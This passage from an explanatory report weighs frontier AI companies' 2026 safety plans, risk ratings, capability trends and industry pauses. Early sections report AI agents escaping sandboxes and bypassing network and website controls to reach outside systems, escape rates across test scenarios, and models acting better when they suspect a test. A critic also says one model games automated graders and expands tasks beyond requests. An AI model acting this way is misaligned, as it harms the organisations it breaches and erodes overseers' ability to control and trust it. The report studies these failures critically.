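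The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported another case in September. An OpenAI agent got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance and opened non-public files. Investigators found no patient records among them. Google and Meta had also reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), which cites the news agency AFP. As of early December, none of the incidents at the three companies had had major consequences.

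Faulty test set-ups explain some of these incidents better than others. Anthropic's models could reach the three organisations because the test environment was wrongly connected to the internet, and a model told to attack a practice target may treat a real one the same way. In the Hugging Face incident, the set-up was also weak, but the agents had to find a way through it. In the Australian incident, the controls were the website's own, so a better test environment might have kept the agent away from the site but would not have changed what it did there.

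Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested how often its models cross such boundaries by running them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most of the scenarios, a model could succeed only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used passwords or files outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios | Approximate number out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
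| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 700 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 380 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 60 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 55 |

Anthropic made this improvement in five months, between releasing Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. It is the best evidence that developers can correct this kind of behaviour. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, part of the improvement could disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing, and research into the models' inner workings.

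Even a 3% rate could matter, since a company may run a model on an enormous number of tasks. The test scenarios pushed the models towards escaping, so the rate in normal work should be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

The incidents caused little known harm, which supports the claim that present risk is limited. But they weaken the assumption that developers can reliably keep their models within set limits or will quickly notice when they fail to do so. Singer and colleagues conclude that once-hypothetical risks, such as unauthorised access to outside databases, have become documented concerns.

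### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the chance that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. The incidents changed that rating.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating | Explanation or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | A pilot report, with an outside review by METR |
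| February 2026 | All relevant models | Very low | The first full Risk Report |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | The summary at first said "low" by mistake |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low | Not more capable overall than Fable 5, with no new worrying tendencies |
| August 14, 2026 | All relevant models | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Continued uncertainty after the incidents |
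| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Outside tests by METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the earliest of these ratings, as practice for later obligations. The July rating, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, rested largely on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated. If the Fable 5 rating was too optimistic, the July rating probably was too.

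Three weeks later, Anthropic's August Risk Report raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, Anthropic said the change reflected its greater uncertainty. The models had not necessarily become more dangerous in those three weeks. Some of Anthropic's own incidents dated back to April, so its models had already entered other organisations' systems when it rated Opus 5 "very low".

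These ratings are Anthropic's judgments, not calculated probabilities. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that a dangerous hidden goal would be surprising given how earlier models behaved, what training rewards, and how hard researchers have found it to produce a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. It also reports that tests before release found no dangerous and coherent goals, only misbehaviour in particular contexts. These are reasonable grounds, but they come from past models and from tests, and both become less reliable if newer models differ from older ones or can recognise a test.

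*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned because of something that happens inside it while it produces an answer, even if the answer looks harmless. A record of good behaviour is therefore useful evidence of alignment but cannot prove it.

Safeguards are also part of the argument, and the evidence for them can be narrower than it first appears. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Three days later, the company clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. It deserves credit for the correction, which outsiders could hardly have made.

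Words like "low" carry little information, because one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in 100 and another one chance in 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't say which is closer. In its June assessment, Anthropic wrote "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section. It corrected the mistake on June 25, about two weeks after the release. A numerical error of the same size would probably have been easier to notice.

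OpenAI uses "critical" to describe a model's ability before safeguards, while Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The two ratings don't necessarily conflict, even for similar models, because a model can be highly capable of cyberattacks and still pose a low overall risk if the safeguards work.

The rating for automated AI research is more contested. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in August but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure how capable the models were. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts Anthropic's November rating for misalignment but strongly disputes its conclusion about automated research. He cites METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

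Ratings of released models also don't show the public some of the present risk, which comes from unreleased models. Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

### Did the plans cover these failures?

Defenders can read the events of 2026 as a qualified success. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The companies disclosed embarrassing failures, repaired their test environments and paused some of their work. Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the resulting model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it was given.

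Critics can point out that these failures happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most detailed plans and scored highest in SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks. One took months to disclose that its models had entered other organisations' systems, and the other learned of its breach from the victim. Critics can also argue that the damage was small partly because the agents' goals happened to be fairly harmless, such as finding out how a test was scored.

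Both accounts are accurate, but the defenders focus on how much harm occurred, while the critics ask whether the companies' controls kept it small. The critics' question matters more for judging a safety plan, because a company can't count on the next group of agents having equally harmless aims.

The published plans covered these failures only in part. An if-then commitment assumes that the company first tests a model, finds that it has reached a threshold, and then adds safeguards. At Hugging Face, the test itself caused the accident. OpenAI had to have safeguards during development only for "Critical" models, and in July it had not yet given any model that rating. The agents' autonomous abilities were still only research subjects, with no thresholds that would have required OpenAI to act.

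No threshold for misaligned AI or cyberattacks would have done much to prevent Anthropic from misconfiguring its test environment, because a company can meet every threshold-based commitment in its plan and still make an ordinary engineering error. One simple remedy is to have a second person check that a test machine is offline before anyone runs a model that can attack other computers.

The classifier gap, by contrast, was a failure to carry out the plan and check the result. Anthropic's plan clearly required filters against chemical and biological misuse, and the company had built them. More detailed promises would have helped only if one of them had required regular tests that the filters were running everywhere they should.

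Anthropic's safety plan mostly doesn't cover the reported intrusion into the company's business systems. The plan's security promises are mainly about model weights, a focus that had worried Karnofsky, while the intrusion reportedly involved business software from an outside supplier.

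## How much time there is, and whether to deploy sooner or plan longer

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's Preparedness Framework was fifteen months old and still treated long-range autonomy as a subject for research. Whether fifteen months is a long time for a safety plan depends on how much the models change over that period.

### How quickly models improve

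The best-known measure of this change is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

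A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, but it can't do everything a person does in two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR hires know little about a project beforehand, so METR's two-hour tasks resemble two hours' work for a new employee. Even among tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

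The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. METR updated its estimates in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is now 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

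If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to three periods. Six months is the longest Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports, twelve months is the longest California lets a company go without reviewing its framework, and twenty months is the age of OpenAI's framework in December 2026.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 20 months |
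|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 25 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic's estimate | 2.8 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's November update, as reported | 3.2 times | 10 times | 47 times |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 4.2 times | 17 times | 117 times |

A company that revises its safety plan once a year will face models that can handle tasks 3.3 times as long by the next revision if task length doubles every seven months, and eight times as long if it doubles every four.

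This doesn't mean the models will be eight times as dangerous or the whole plan will be obsolete. An if-then commitment is supposed to hold while models improve, and the ability to guide a novice to a weapon is equally dangerous whichever model has it. The tests and safeguards go out of date sooner than the commitments do. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, lost much of their value once its models passed most of them.

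The International AI Safety Report ran into the same problem. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and an update had to follow that October. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that a yearly report could not keep up. Between January and August, the best models' time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

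### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest.

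The results for the best models are correspondingly imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to seventeenfold.

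Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity. A computer program scores every task, so there is little room for judgment. The tasks don't involve dealing with other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting costs. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much tidier than real work and that models do worse on messier ones.

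METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to address some of these problems by including much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

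Figures from inside the companies show a similar gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict.

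OpenAI's own numbers are somewhat less reassuring about the speed of progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

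The benchmarks probably exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job, but progress on real research tasks is still fast compared with a yearly revision of safety plans. The exaggeration is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for office work, because AI has improved fastest at tasks with clear results, and an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2050

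OpenAI's September post on research acceleration sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, about fifteen months after December 2026. A target is weaker evidence of timing than a forecast, and an ambitious target helps a company attract staff and investors.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes the date harder to dismiss. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), reports that METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though the public version omits most of the reasoning behind that figure.

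In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold of two years' progress in one year. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by October METR's central estimate was close to that threshold, and that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it. He notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

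Researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out extra computing power, while Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If AI is the main cause, each better model should speed up research further, but if spending is, progress could slow once companies can no longer increase it so quickly.

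The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), represents the slow view. It reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

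These dates conflict less than they seem to. The panel was asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an automated AI researcher could exist long before that. A model can be dangerous even earlier. For example, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattack ability without claiming that it could replace lawyers or managers. Someone who expects general intelligence in 2050 can therefore think that current safety plans are behind schedule.

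### Preparations that take years

Security against leading states has the longest known lead time of any safeguard in the plans. RAND considers SL5, its highest security grade, out of reach for now, and Anthropic quotes RAND's view that reaching it "will likely require assistance from the national security community". So a company can't reach SL5 just by spending more, and would need help from a government, which may have other priorities.

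If such security took three years to build, a company that started in December 2026 would have it ready in December 2029. That would be 21 months too late for a model that arrived in March 2028 and more than twenty years early for one that arrived in 2050. A company that gave the early date a 25% chance would be accepting a 25% chance of being unprepared, even if its average forecast was much later.

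The rest of society also needs time to prepare. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that in early December, US security agencies issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. The details were still unclear when he wrote. But replacing encryption across the internet takes a long time, and no AI company can do it for everyone.

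### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public to learn from their use and adjust safeguards between releases. It argues that testers can't foresee everything people will do with a model.

If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a company that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A public service with ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times on the first day. Longer planning would help only if someone thought to look for that fault.

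Users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, quickly found ordinary faults. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that the new models needed to be nicer to use and promised to prioritize this in later releases.

OpenAI also learned from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, of whether a model will exceed its authority when its task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

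This is a good example of a company correcting a fault it has seen, but it is weaker evidence for releasing models early, because the breach involved unreleased models. The perfect score also did not mean that OpenAI had solved the problem. Later in September, an agent in a training run got past the company's network controls, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

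Early release also brings benefits sooner. Mozilla could use Claude to repair Firefox only because Anthropic gave Mozilla access to its models. While a company holds a model back, software flaws the model would have found remain open to anyone who finds them another way. Waiting also delays benefits to research and everyday work, so part of the harm falls on people the model would have helped.

The argument from competition is the most influential. If a careful company stops, a less careful rival may take the lead and gain customers and influence over industry practice. The careful company may also lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it dropped its general promise to pause.

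Companies can learn about an AI system's faults by releasing it, but as with any trial and error, some harms can't be undone. Ten faults on the first day are tolerable if each one produces a rude answer, but not if one of them helps somebody release a pathogen.

Every company can use the argument from competition at the same time, as with the argument from marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI can each justify continuing because the other might take the lead. Each may be right about its own position, but if both continue, neither finds out whether the other would have stopped.

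### An invented example: when waiting pays

A company is ready to release a new model. It thinks the model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Waiting three months would lose 3 units of benefits and income, but would give its engineers time to cut that chance to 0.5%. The numbers are made up.

Releasing now has an expected loss of 10 units (1% of 1,000). Waiting reduces this to 5. The company avoids 5 units of expected loss and gives up 3 by waiting, so it should wait.

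But the delay might let a careless rival take the lead, and that possibility adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, a loss of another 3 units. Waiting then loses 6 units in total and gains 5, so the company should release.

| | Release now | Wait, and no careless rival gains | Wait, and a careless rival takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected loss from the company's model | 10 | 5 | 5 |
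| Expected loss added by the rival | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 11 |

With these numbers, waiting is better if the rival's added risk is below 0.2 percentage points and worse if it is above. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a company that wants to release its model can easily choose an estimate that supports doing so.

The size of the disaster also matters. If it would cause a loss of 10,000 units, releasing now has an expected loss of 100, while waiting has an expected loss of 83 even if the careless rival takes the lead. If the disaster is large enough, the ordinary losses from delay hardly matter, and the company only has to ask whether waiting would remove more risk than the rival would add.

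A delay must also reduce the risk enough to justify the wait. If the engineers only cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.8%, the company would gain 2 units but lose 3, and waiting would be a mistake even without a rival.

If the rival agrees to wait too, the risk it adds disappears. A company can therefore be right to refuse to stop alone but still support a pause that binds everyone.

### The pauses of 2026

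The summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned frontier training run until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

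OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September, after the agent got past its network controls. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

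| What stopped | How long | What the company did | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Extended its automated monitoring | No figure published; the monitoring reportedly adds about 20% to the computing needed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned frontier training run | Until August 28 | Strengthened its controls | No figure published; Astra's release began on September 3 |
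| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Worked on alignment and security | No figure published; Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September; at least partly over by mid-November | Worked on additional safeguards | A competitive disadvantage, according to OpenAI |
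| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Developed the later version | At least several weeks without the planned model |

OpenAI does not appear to have said exactly when its September pause ended. The pause cannot have stayed fully in place for more than about eight weeks, because GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November 19.

The pauses seem to have set OpenAI back only a little. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and was three points behind it on another index. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, but it was still among the leaders after them. Anthropic's pause did not deter investors. The company sold shares to the public in November, in what Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, called a "blockbuster"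 offering.

A longer pause that also covered internal work could set a company back far more. OpenAI reported a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that losing the agents for three months would seriously disrupt the researchers' work.

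The September pause was evidently much milder than that. The median researcher's use of AI was worth $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. Some of that rise may have been recovery from the pause, but researchers clearly did not work without AI for long.

It is harder to tell how much the pauses improved safety. OpenAI extended its monitoring and moved researchers to safety and alignment, where recorded working time rose by 77% from January to September, with much of the growth coming after the breach. But Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is still "pretty misaligned". He complains that it often optimizes for what an automated grader would reward and expands tasks beyond what the user asked for. This is one critic's judgment, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with the version the company shelved.

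The invented example depended on how much risk a careless rival would add. That risk was probably also small when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company best placed to benefit was Anthropic, and SaferAI had given the two companies' written plans almost the same score. A year-long pause would add more of this risk, because companies with much weaker plans would have time to catch up. The events of 2026 suggest that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its place. They don't help much in judging Karnofsky's objection to promising a pause, which concerned delays that might last for years.

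### Calls to slow the whole industry

In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on how fast they advance, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but the other steps need partners, since coordination is meant to keep a careful company from being overtaken.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that AI executives were jointly calling for a slowdown in research. According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk wanted American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release. These tests would give each company some evidence of how dangerous its rivals' models are, which it mostly has to guess now. Rubio-Licht doubts that Chinese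 companies would be easy to persuade.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not that a company would do so if the delay were long and a rival were about to overtake it.

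President Trump's opposition matters more, because the government could make a slowdown binding on every American company. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he then promised never to "stifle" AI. The companies are asking the government for coordination, but Rubio-Licht notes that the administration does not believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry is warning about.

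Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to make proposals. In early December, Mowshowitz reported that Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed five things for legislation to include and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI published its base models' scores over time on perplexity, the shared measure it had suggested. But the companies do not appear to have agreed on a common pace, and both released more capable models in November.
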